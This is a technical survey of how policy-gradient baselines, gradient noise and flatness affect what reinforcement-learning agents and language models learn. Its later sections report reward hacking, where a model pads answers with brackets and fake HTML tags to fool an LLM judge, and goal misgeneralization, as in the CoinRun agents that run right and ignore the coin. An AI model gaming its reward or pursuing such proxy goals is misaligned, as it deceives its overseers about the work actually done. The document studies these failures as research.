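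## How a baseline steers learning through the data it collects

In the regularizer account, a baseline affects learning by changing the amount and shape of the gradient noise. A rival account is that the effects come from the sign of the updates. The policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just tried if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. Since the policy collects its own training data, an early tendency to repeat actions can affect everything it learns later.

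If the baseline is below every reward, each update raises the probability of the sampled action, even a bad one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is above most rewards, most updates lower the probability of the sampled action, and the policy keeps sampling other actions.

### How a policy gets stuck

In their simplest example, two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0, and p is the probability of choosing the better one. Under the natural policy gradient with step size α and baseline b, the policy parameter θ changes by α(1 − b)/p after the better action and by αb/(1 − p) after the worse one. With a baseline of −1, taking the worse action lowers θ, which makes that action more likely to be chosen again.

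Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the policy starts at even odds. If it first picks the worse action, θ falls by 1 and p falls from 0.5 to 0.27. A second bad pick is now more likely and would take p to 0.16, and a third would take it to 0.09. Each bad pick cuts the odds of the better action by at least 39%, so those odds can shrink toward zero before the policy ever tries it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the bad picks gives about 24%, which is the share of runs that never try the better action, however long training lasts.

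Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The policy ended on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, updating on either action raises θ, so every step improves the policy.

Gradient noise does not explain this result, even though a baseline of −1 gives a noisier gradient than one between 0 and 1. Baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline b*, which is 1 − p here, give equally noisy gradients but still affect learning differently. The table shows the change in θ, in units of the step size, for p = 0.1 and baselines 1.5 above and below b*.

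| Baseline | After the better action (1 pick in 10) | After the worse action (9 picks in 10) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +16 | −0.67 | +1 | 25 |
| 2.4 | −14 | +2.67 | +1 | 25 |

The mean and variance are identical, but typical runs differ greatly. With the low baseline, nine in ten steps make the policy worse. The average step is positive only because of a rare large jump, which becomes rarer with every bad step. With the high baseline, nine in ten steps improve the policy, although an occasional good pick sets it back.

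Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline more than 1 below b* can trap the policy on the worse action forever. The policy converges to the better action if the baseline differs from b* by less than 1. For baselines at least 1 above b*, they proved only that θ eventually exceeds any given level, not that it stays above it.

### When the least noisy baseline fails

With two actions, learning with b* always reaches the best action, but with three it may not. Chung and colleagues tested three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picked the worst action 88% of the time and the best only 0.6% of the time. Some runs got stuck on the second-best action with b* as well as with the lower baseline b* − ½. All the runs with the value baseline reached the best action, though slowly.

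The natural gradient changes only the sampled action's logit, by α(R − b)/π(a). b* then weights each reward by one over the action's probability, so it depends mostly on the rewards of rare actions. Suppose a policy picks the best action 5% of the time, the second best 90% and the worst 5%. The table shows the change in the sampled action's logit, in units of the step size. The variance excludes changes that shift all three logits equally, since these do not affect the policy.

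| Baseline | Best action | Second best | Worst | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (b* − ½) | +19.9 | +0.77 | −0.1 | 13.0 |
| 0.505 (b*) | +9.9 | +0.22 | −10.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.68 (value baseline) | +6.4 | +0.02 | −13.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.85 | +3.0 | −0.17 | −17.0 | 9.4 |
| 1.005 (b* + ½) | −0.1 | −0.34 | −20.1 | 13.0 |

This policy picks the second-best action nine times in ten, so the updates that follow that action matter most. With b*, each of those updates makes the action more likely, because the rare worst action lowers b* below the second-best action's reward of 0.7. With a baseline of 0.85, each update makes the action less likely, even though the gradient is about 50% noisier than with b*.

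Chung and colleagues proved that on this problem, the policy has a positive probability of settling on the wrong action when the baseline is b*. With any baseline between the best and second-best rewards, it settles on the best action with probability 1, despite the higher variance. Nobody could normally choose such a baseline in advance, because that requires knowing the two highest rewards.

The effect depends on the initial policy. When all three actions started out equally likely, b* and the value baseline both performed very well, and only the low baseline still produced failures. Smaller learning rates also weakened the effect. A higher baseline is not always better, because a large enough one adds so much variance that performance falls.

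### How quickly a policy can safely become certain

A policy can get stuck on one action forever only if the probability of picking any other action falls fast enough. Suppose this probability is about 1/t after the policy has picked the same action t times in a row. The sum of these probabilities over t is infinite, so the policy is sure to pick another action eventually. If the probability falls as 1/t² or exponentially, the sum is finite and the policy may never pick another action.

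*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* applies this test to natural gradients. Without a baseline, each pick of an action with a positive reward raises its logit by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of the alternatives falls exponentially. With the value baseline, the advantage of a dominant action shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of it. In the three-action example, the second-best action has an advantage of 0.02 when its probability is 90%, but only 0.002 when its probability is 99% and the rest is split equally. The dominant action's logit therefore grows only logarithmically, and the probability of the alternatives falls no faster than 1/t.

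Eventually the policy samples a better action, which becomes more likely and raises the expected reward. Once the value baseline exceeds the dominant action's reward, that action starts to become less likely. The paper proves that training with the value baseline converges to the best action with probability 1, and that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The value baseline makes updates less noisy, even though their variance is unbounded with or without it. For example, a rare action with a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001 contributes 1,000 to the average squared update without a baseline, but only 90 with a value baseline of 0.7. The proof shows that convergence does not require bounded variance, but reducing the variance could still be useful.

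The guarantee also requires the baseline to be the exact expected reward and, when rewards are noisy, the step size to depend on quantities that a learner would not know. Convergence can be very slow. In a simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with 88% probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million steps to leave the inferior action.

### Situations that the policy stops visiting

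When a problem has more than one situation, committal updates also affect which situations the agent reaches. Chung and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms had goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room had a goal worth 1. The farthest goal was still the best after discounting for the longer journey, worth about 0.87 compared with 0.54 for the better of the other two.

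The experiment used natural gradients and the exact expected reward of every action, with results averaged over 50 runs for each baseline. Policies trained with lower baselines became deterministic sooner and often earned less. With a baseline of b* − 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines kept behaviour more varied and usually earned more, but did not fully converge to the best route.

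The results with ordinary policy gradients were less clear. Baselines equally far above and below b* performed similarly in the four rooms. Chung and colleagues suspected that a fixed offset from b* was a poor match for advantages that ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1. When they scaled the offset to the advantages in each situation, the higher baseline again kept behaviour more varied, but this time the agent earned less reward.

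In a smaller grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, ordinary gradients did reproduce the original pattern. Negative baselines led to faster learning but sometimes to a suboptimal policy, while higher baselines made the optimal policy more likely. The baselines were not matched for variance, so both sign and noise may have contributed.

### Eventual success with ordinary gradients

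Because ordinary gradient updates shrink as the policy becomes certain, even repeated committal updates make the alternatives rare no faster than about 1/t.

For problems with a single situation and one logit per action, Mei and colleagues proved that training without a baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 if the constant step size is sufficiently small. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. Its proof first shows that the policy cannot keep sampling only one action forever, then that the best action is sampled infinitely often and its probability tends to one.

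In this theory, a baseline helps only by narrowing the range of the advantages, which improves the constants in the bounds and permits larger steps. In one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, a baseline even slowed learning. The best of ten actions started with a probability of 2% or 3%, and the baseline was the average reward so far. The policy mostly picked a suboptimal action, so the baseline soon approached that action's reward. The best action then had only a small advantage the few times the policy sampled it, and its probability grew more slowly than without a baseline. A low baseline can therefore help a policy escape a suboptimal action if it samples the better one, even though it also makes the policy more likely to repeat the worse one.

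Both theorems assume that no two actions have the same average reward. Without ties, the expected gradient approaches zero only as the policy becomes certain of one action. If two actions tie for best, the gradient is also zero for every mixture of them, so the proofs do not show that the policy settles on either. *Small steps no more* leaves this case open. The assumption excludes reward-equivalent actions, which matter most to the conjecture. Even where the theorems apply, they do not establish which of several equally rewarded policies a neural network will learn.

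A policy that eventually converges may also take far longer to do so than a training run of ordinary length. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0 and the step size is 0.1. A policy that follows the exact gradient needs about 1,100 steps to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 100,000 steps if it starts from 0.01%. A few committal updates early in training can therefore add a very large number of later steps, even if those steps have no noise.

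Noise and large steps can make the delay longer. *Small steps no more* reports simulations with four actions, using ten runs of a million steps at each of several step sizes. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged. At a step size of 100, one run was still far from the best reward, and at 1,000, three runs were.

Adding noise through a worse baseline does not reliably get a policy off such a plateau. In *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg (2021) initialized policies to choose the worst of three actions almost every time, where the actions had average rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A policy that stayed near its starting point had only about a 9% chance of trying either of the other two actions in a 1,000-step run.

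Removing the baseline did not help these policies escape, because the gradient noise still vanished near certainty. Adding separate Gaussian noise to the gradient did help them escape when the noise was strong enough. But the same noise hurt policies that started at even odds, and Garg reports that it did not help nearly certain policies escape in tasks with several steps. Noise from a poor baseline can therefore have quite different effects from independent noise of the same size, so experiments with one are weak evidence about the other.

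### Learning to stop winning

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) describes a case in which a policy can lose access to useful data after a good start. A learner bid in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bid 5. It paid its bid only when it won, and each win counted toward a payment at the end. A learner that always bid below 5 therefore earned exactly zero. The policies began by bidding about 10, so they won at first.

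The best bids were just above 5, close to the point where the learner stopped winning, so an overly large update could move most bids below that point. Without a baseline, an episode with no wins had a return of zero and produced no update. A positive baseline gave the same episode a negative advantage, so the update made low bids less likely. This helped only while some episodes still included wins. Once nearly every return was zero, the learned baseline no longer pushed the policy consistently toward recovery.

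Kumar and colleagues trained REINFORCE with and without a learned value baseline, using three runs per setting. With rectified linear outputs and a fixed learning rate, the baseline made no difference to how they classified the results:

| Learning rate | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 early collapses | 3 early collapses |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 early collapses, 1 low reward | 2 early collapses, 1 low reward |
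| 10⁻⁵ | 3 never learned to earn a useful reward | 3 never learned to earn a useful reward |

When Kumar and colleagues used a smoother output function and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the baseline helped: rewards were much steadier than without it, when they repeatedly fell and recovered. At 10⁻⁴, training failed with or without the baseline. When they instead adjusted the learning rate to keep the updates at a nearly constant length, every REINFORCE run kept a high reward, whether or not it used the baseline.

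The results suggest that step size mattered more than the baseline, but three runs per setting are too few to rule out modest differences, and adding the baseline changed both the signs of the updates and their noise. The constant-length comparison is also imperfect because, in the runs with a baseline, the limit covered updates to both the policy and the network that predicts its value.

Kumar and colleagues also trained policies with an actor-critic method, in which predicted values replaced some of the future rewards. Several of these policies improved substantially and then collapsed. Near one collapse, the critic's errors made losing bids look better than bids just above 5, though they were worse. Such errors change the average gradient, so these collapses are not evidence about the effect of a baseline alone.

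### Separating the data from the noise

Two baselines can lead to different policies even without an implicit regularizer. A committal baseline can make a softmax policy nearly certain sooner, and once the policy is nearly certain, small changes to its parameters barely affect expected reward, whether or not the actions it favours are good. An experiment could therefore find flatter policies with a noisier baseline even if the noise itself did not steer learning towards flatness. In a task with many situations, the baseline can also determine which situations the policy stops visiting and therefore stops learning to handle.

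A fair test of the conjecture must change the noise without also making the policy more or less likely to repeat its recent actions. One way is to take an ordinary baseline b and, at each step, use b + d or b − d according to a coin toss that is independent of the action. This adds −ds or +ds to the gradient estimate with equal probability. For every sampled action, the average update is the same as with b, but the noise covariance increases by d²F. If larger values of d led to flatter policies that were no more deterministic, the committal effect could not easily explain the flatness.

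Another way is to sample actions from a separate policy that does not depend on the baseline. Two runs with different baselines could then learn from the same sequence of actions and rewards. Weighting each update by the learned policy's probability of the action, divided by the sampling policy's, keeps the average gradient correct. Chung and colleagues proved that natural gradients then converge to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the sampling policy's probability of each action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t over time, if it shrinks at all. The weights add noise, so the experimenter would still need to measure the total noise in each run.

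## What experiments show about noise, flatness and behaviour

No published experiment seems to have varied only the quality of the baseline and then checked which of several equally rewarded behaviours the policy learned. The available evidence is indirect, because some experiments change the amount of noise but measure only reward, while others measure behaviour but make the policy flatter by means unrelated to a baseline.

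### Changing the amount of noise

The simplest way to change gradient noise is to change the batch size. In 2023, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro reported that smaller batches often improved value-based agents at Atari games, an early sign that noise might help in reinforcement learning. Value-based agents learn to predict the reward that will follow each action, then pick the action with the highest prediction. These agents have no policy-gradient baseline, and the improvement was in the games they trained on, so it does not show that noise leads to more general policies.

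Wei and colleagues, who measured the gradients of PPO and GRPO, also compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. They varied both the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on its critic's predictions. The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics questions for a 3-billion-parameter model, and command-line tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO was level or ahead with 1,024 and 4,096. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. In the control tasks, policies trained with the critic only as a baseline scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of those trained with its predictions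 also replacing some later rewards. The critic's role as a baseline therefore seems to explain most of the benefit of the versions of PPO that use the critic lightly.

This pattern fits the textbook view that less noise means faster learning. The language models were tested on new problems, but the scores measured only how many they solved, so two models with the same score could have used different strategies. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also used more data.

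The control experiments were also limited as tests of the conjecture because every update had the same length, so noise mostly affected the direction of a step. In the longest version of HalfCheetah, the noise-to-signal ratio of GRPO's gradient was about 4,000 for a single trajectory. By the cosine formula, the part of each step perpendicular to the true gradient is 99.8% of the step's length with a batch of 16, and 89% with a batch of 1,024. A 64-fold cut in variance therefore shortens the perpendicular part by only about a tenth.

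In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using GRPO with 8 answers per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. They raised Adam's learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. After equal numbers of training answers, the runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per update had nearly the same accuracy on AIME competition problems, but the runs with the two largest batch sizes differed from them in accuracy.

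The learning-rate rule cancels the sixteenfold reduction in gradient variance, which could explain why the reduction seemed to have no effect on what the model learned. When noise dominates, Adam's random steps scale with the learning rate. A run with 1,024 prompts per update takes one sixteenth as many steps as a run with 64, and each step is four times as long. After the same number of answers, the random steps add up to the same variance in both runs, and progress along the true gradient is also the same. Any preference that noise creates among solutions should therefore be about equally strong in both.

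Li and colleagues also doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, which should have roughly halved the accumulated variance per answer. That run needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy. They reported only accuracy and gradient size, so it is unknown whether the run learned a different kind of policy. They note that runs with equal performance may still have learned different policies.

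### Making policies flatter on purpose

Several experiments test the other half of the conjecture, that flatter policies behave differently. Two of them use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the reward fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This steers training away from policies that lose a lot of reward after a small change in their parameters.

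*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) compares PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots, with five runs of each method and otherwise identical settings. SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from about 15,200 to 276 for HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 for Walker2d, and from 131 to 81 for Hopper. Lee and Yoon then added random noise to the trained robots' actions. The table gives average rewards.

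| Robot | PPO, normal | PPO, noisy actions | PPO with SAM, normal | PPO with SAM, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

The flatter policies kept more of their reward in all three cases. They also earned more under normal conditions, so the two methods did not produce policies with equal reward. The normal rewards were closest on Walker2d, where they were only 5% apart. There the ordinary policy kept 12% of its reward under noisy actions, and the flatter one kept 40%. Making Walker2d's torso 20% heavier cut the ordinary policy's reward from 4,957 to 782 but did not reduce the flatter policy's reward.

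In a separate navigation task, the PPO agent learned to take the shortest path, through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The agent trained with SAM kept a safer distance from them.

It is less clear that flatness produced by gradient noise would bring the same robustness. For a policy with one action dimension, whose mean action f is at a peak of the reward r, the curvature with respect to the parameters is a product:

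|tr H| = |r″(f)|·‖∇f‖²

The first factor measures how sharply reward falls when the action changes, and the second how strongly the action responds to the parameters. Reducing the first makes a policy more robust to noisy actions, but reducing the second does not. In the two-parameter Gaussian policy, baseline noise slowly moves the parameters from (2, 0.5) toward (1, 1). This cuts the curvature from 8.5 to 4, but the mean action is the same at both points, so the same action noise reduces both policies' reward by the same amount.

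The same issue appears in Lee and Yoon's theorem. If reward stays constant when the parameters move by up to some distance, then the policy tolerates action disturbances up to a certain size. That size is at most about the distance multiplied by the sensitivity of the action to the parameters. A policy that is flat only because its actions barely respond to its parameters may tolerate very little disturbance.

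Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues made policies flatter with an entropy bonus. They trained ten PPO policies at each of five bonus levels to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective after that. The researchers later added noise to the policies' observations.

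In the Lorenz system, policies trained with larger early bonuses were more robust to the noise. In the other system, robustness rose with the bonus up to a medium size, then fell at the largest. The trace of the Fisher matrix, used to measure flatness, followed the same pattern, including the reversal. An early difference in training therefore had a lasting effect on behaviour, even though the final objective was identical. But the bonus also changed which situations the policies explored, and the researchers did not vary flatness separately, so the link between flatness and robustness is only a correlation.

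*Flat-RLVR* studies the effect of using SAM in GRPO to train language models. Its main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with three random seeds and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss increase after random parameter changes | 0.443 | 0.060 |
| pass@1 | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| pass@256 | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Problems that only the original model could solve | 6.3% | 2.8% |
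| Problems that only the trained model could solve | 5.4% | 6.3% |

Here single-attempt accuracy is nearly equal, so this is closer to a comparison of policies with equal reward. The flatter model seems to have kept more of the original model's range of solutions, and the gap between the probabilities of common and rare correct answers grew more slowly. A softmax policy can also become flat by becoming nearly certain, but that is an unlikely explanation here because the flatter model was more varied.

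The evidence is still modest. The 95% intervals for pass@256 extend about 3 to 4 points on each side and overlap. The method also subtracts the mean from each gradient and varies the strength of SAM with prompt difficulty, so flatness was not the only thing that changed. On a programming benchmark, pass@256 rose more, from 85.6% to 89.6%, but pass@1 fell from 56.7% to 54.5%.

### Flatness and reward hacking

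A policy hacks its reward when it exploits errors in the reward to score highly without doing what people intended. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a preference for flatness can prevent this. Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes the squared length of the gradient. At each update it computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, recomputes the gradient, and uses the difference between the two gradients to steer toward parameters where the gradient is shorter.

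In one experiment, models were trained on school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems after training. The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
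| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the smaller model filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which steeply raised the judge's scores while true accuracy fell. The gradient's norm grew as this reward hacking began. With gradient regularization, neither model's accuracy collapsed.

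Part of the improvement came from better training in general. When a simple rule checked the answers instead of the judge, gradient regularization still raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% in the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% in the larger one. The gains were much larger with the judge, which suggests that the penalty also reduced hacking.

These results are less informative about gradient noise. The hacking policy received a higher reward from the judge than an honest policy would have, so a preference that only applied between policies with equal reward could not have stopped it. An implicit penalty from noise would have to outweigh the extra reward, whereas Ackermann and colleagues could set the strength of their explicit penalty directly.

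The choice of baseline may affect the penalty, because it changes the gradient noise. The method computes both of its gradients from the same sampled answers. The squared length of a sampled gradient is, on average, the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise, so the penalty probably also steers training away from places where the gradient is noisy. The experiments used the group mean as the baseline throughout, so they did not test the baseline's effect on the penalty.

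Another of their experiments had no explicit penalty for sharpness. They used a KL penalty when training models to summarize Reddit posts, but regularly reset the reference policy to the current one. After each reset, the reward rose and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after the reward had levelled off, and the policy became flatter and the reward model more accurate on the policy's outputs. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty did not match this, although in theory it leads to the same best policy.

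Ackermann and colleagues attribute the result to an implicit gradient penalty in SGD, but finite step sizes can produce such a penalty even without noise. The gradient should also get smaller whenever training approaches an optimum, so the measurements do not show that noise led to the flatter policies.

Kim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models*, similarly found that flattening the reward with respect to both its input and the model's parameters was the most effective way to reduce reward hacking in image generators. It is doubtful whether this holds generally. In a discussion of *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the reward function does not distinguish hacking from other ways of earning reward, so there is no general reason for hacking policies to be more sensitive to parameter changes than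 honest ones. For instance, a judge that reliably rewards long answers might create a broad, flat region of bad policies.

### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model. This rival account of what training selects does not rely on noise or flatness. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities become more different.

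Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained one set of models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty, and another with supervised learning. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept almost all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

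A smaller experiment shows more directly that the choice between equally correct policies matters. A network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. A policy that always answered 4 for even images was therefore as correct as one that spread its answers over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this skill it lost.

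How much the network forgot depended closely on how far its answers about digits had moved from those of the starting model. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Equally correct policies thus behaved differently on another task, and forgetting depended on which policy the network learned, whatever the training method.

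Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the preference to the source of the training data. A model that learns from its own answers can only reinforce what it already tends to do, while a teacher's answers can move it far from its current behaviour. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards and a suitable family of policies, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. Their proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the model's own correct answers and refitting the policy to them.

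Ordinary policy gradients need not behave this way. The earlier model gives two correct answers probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer 70%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the two-to-one ratio, with probabilities of 67% and 33%, and its KL divergence from the initial model is 1.20. But if each answer has its own logit, following the exact gradient keeps increasing the ratio. In the limit, the first answer has all the probability and the divergence is 1.61. The principle is therefore better supported as a comparison with supervised learning than as an exact rule about where policy gradients end.

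In this account, the average update keeps the policy close to the starting model even without noise, while random drift between equally good answers tends to move it away. A better baseline reduces gradient noise, so it should also reduce forgetting. If noise instead selects more general policies, as the conjecture holds, a better baseline could worsen behaviour outside the training task.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how training on correct answers can damage an earlier skill. In their model, each of two meanings has several wordings, just as "4" and "four" express the same answer. The reward depends only on the meaning. Supervised training copies the teacher's preferred wordings, and the resulting parameter changes can push the policy's answers to other prompts toward the wrong meaning. If the policy starts with no preference between wordings,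 reinforcement learning with exact gradients never creates one.

Liang and colleagues simulated eight tasks in a row. When they averaged updates over many prompts, reinforcement learning forgot nothing, while supervised learning forgot at every learning rate they tried. With only 25 prompts per task, noise from sampling prompts raised the error of reinforcement learning, though the error stayed below that of supervised learning. But a baseline cannot remove this noise, and these simulations did not sample actions. In a further test that did sample actions, they again found little forgetting under reinforcement learning.

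Lai and colleagues, who also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, have argued that the variance of rewards acts as a regularizer in fine-tuning. There is a simple reason why it could. For any one prompt,

‖∇J‖ ≤ sd(R)·√E[‖s‖²]

where sd(R) is the standard deviation of the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is small for prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so they barely change the model. This limit applies to the true gradient, and a baseline cannot affect it because subtracting a constant does not alter the variance of the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes the effect.

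### The closest experiment to a direct test

*RL's Razor* also reports an experiment that comes close to testing the baseline itself. Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from its own answers or, as Lai and colleagues had proposed, because it also learns from wrong ones. They trained a model on science questions with four methods. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE used the model's own answers. Supervised learning and SimPO used answers from elsewhere, and SimPO also learned from wrong answers.

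The REINFORCE version gave each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer an advantage of 0, so it was a policy gradient without a baseline. It still behaved much like GRPO. Both stayed closer to the starting model than the other two methods and forgot less at the same accuracy on the new task.

The difference in noise was probably substantial. If the length of the score is unrelated to the reward, the average squared advantage is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with the exact value baseline, where p is the model's accuracy. Leaving out the baseline then roughly doubles the noise variance from sampling answers, relative to the true gradient, when accuracy is 50%, and makes it ten times as large when accuracy is 90%. If this noise strongly affected unrelated abilities, the effect should have been visible.

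Shenfeld and colleagues could easily have missed a weaker effect. Scores on general benchmarks can detect the loss of a skill, but they may not distinguish two strategies that work equally well on familiar questions. The researchers also did not report gradient noise or flatness. Unlike the other method, GRPO divided by the standard deviation and made wrong answers less likely, and either difference could have hidden an effect of noise.

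The *IsoCompute Playbook* experiment isolated the baseline more cleanly, since it changed only the number of answers used to compute the baseline. But even the smaller number gave such an accurate estimate that the noise from sampling answers would have differed by only about 1%. The experiment also measured performance, not which strategy the model had learned.

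## What noise-driven selection would mean for learned goals

Reward-equivalent policies matter for safety because they can pursue different goals. In a new situation, a system may competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It can be worse than ordinary failure because the system keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

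### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin". When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

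Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. If the choice between the two goals had been random, some agents should have gone for the coin, so something must have favoured going right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the network and training algorithm are biased towards goals that are easier to learn, perhaps because they depend on simpler features. Gradient noise could contribute to such a bias, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes.

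Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. The problem also occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on data in which the correct option was always A learned to pursue that position.

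The CoinRun critic, which supplies the baseline, learned to value a location, while the policy learned to move in a direction. Both proxies work on ordinary training levels, but the critic is likely to misjudge a level with a displaced coin. The baseline may therefore be least accurate and noisiest on the few levels from which the agent could learn the difference between the goals.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

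Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents had one target, and others had a second target in a later stage of training. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

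The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Scores fitted for each object and agent predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and an established preference for one feature made agents learn less about other features that appeared with it.

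Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value and simulates how policy-gradient training would change these values. The network learns to value more salient features faster. Suppose crosses have a salience of 2 and red has a salience of 1, all values start at zero, and features don't affect one another. Training on a red cross then gives a black cross 80% of the red cross's value and a red ring 20%.

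The simulation follows the exact gradient of its simplified objective, with no gradient noise. Even so, a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. The average update may therefore largely determine which reward-equivalent goal an agent learns. The agent learns the more salient feature first, and once pursuing that feature brings nearly all the reward, there is little pressure to learn the other.

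Noise could explain some of the remaining prediction error. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so their results cannot separate chance from flaws in the model.

### Simple policies and the local learning coefficient

Another theory predicts which policy training will find from how precisely each policy's parameters need to be set. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is based on regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible expected reward.

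Suppose the regret near an optimal policy is θ². The range of θ with regret below a small number ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), and the exponent, 1/2, is the LLC. If the regret is θ⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Each additional parameter that contributes its own squared term adds 1/2 to the LLC. A policy with a low LLC is simple in the sense that a large volume of nearby parameters performs almost as well.

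The theorem of Elliott and colleagues concerns an idealized learner that maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible parameters. After n episodes, the log-probability of the parameters around a policy is approximately

−nG − λ ln n

plus a constant shared by all policies. Here G is the policy's measured regret and λ is its LLC. The first term favours high reward and the second favours simplicity. Because the first grows faster with n, a simple policy can be preferred early on and lose to a better but more complex one later. The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state, which holds, for example, in deterministic environments with an optimal policy available.

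The predicted pattern was tested by training a network to steer a mouse toward cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the runs used to compare LLCs, the cheese appeared at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The table shows average estimates from 25 runs.

| Stage | Behaviour | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible | 126 |
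| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

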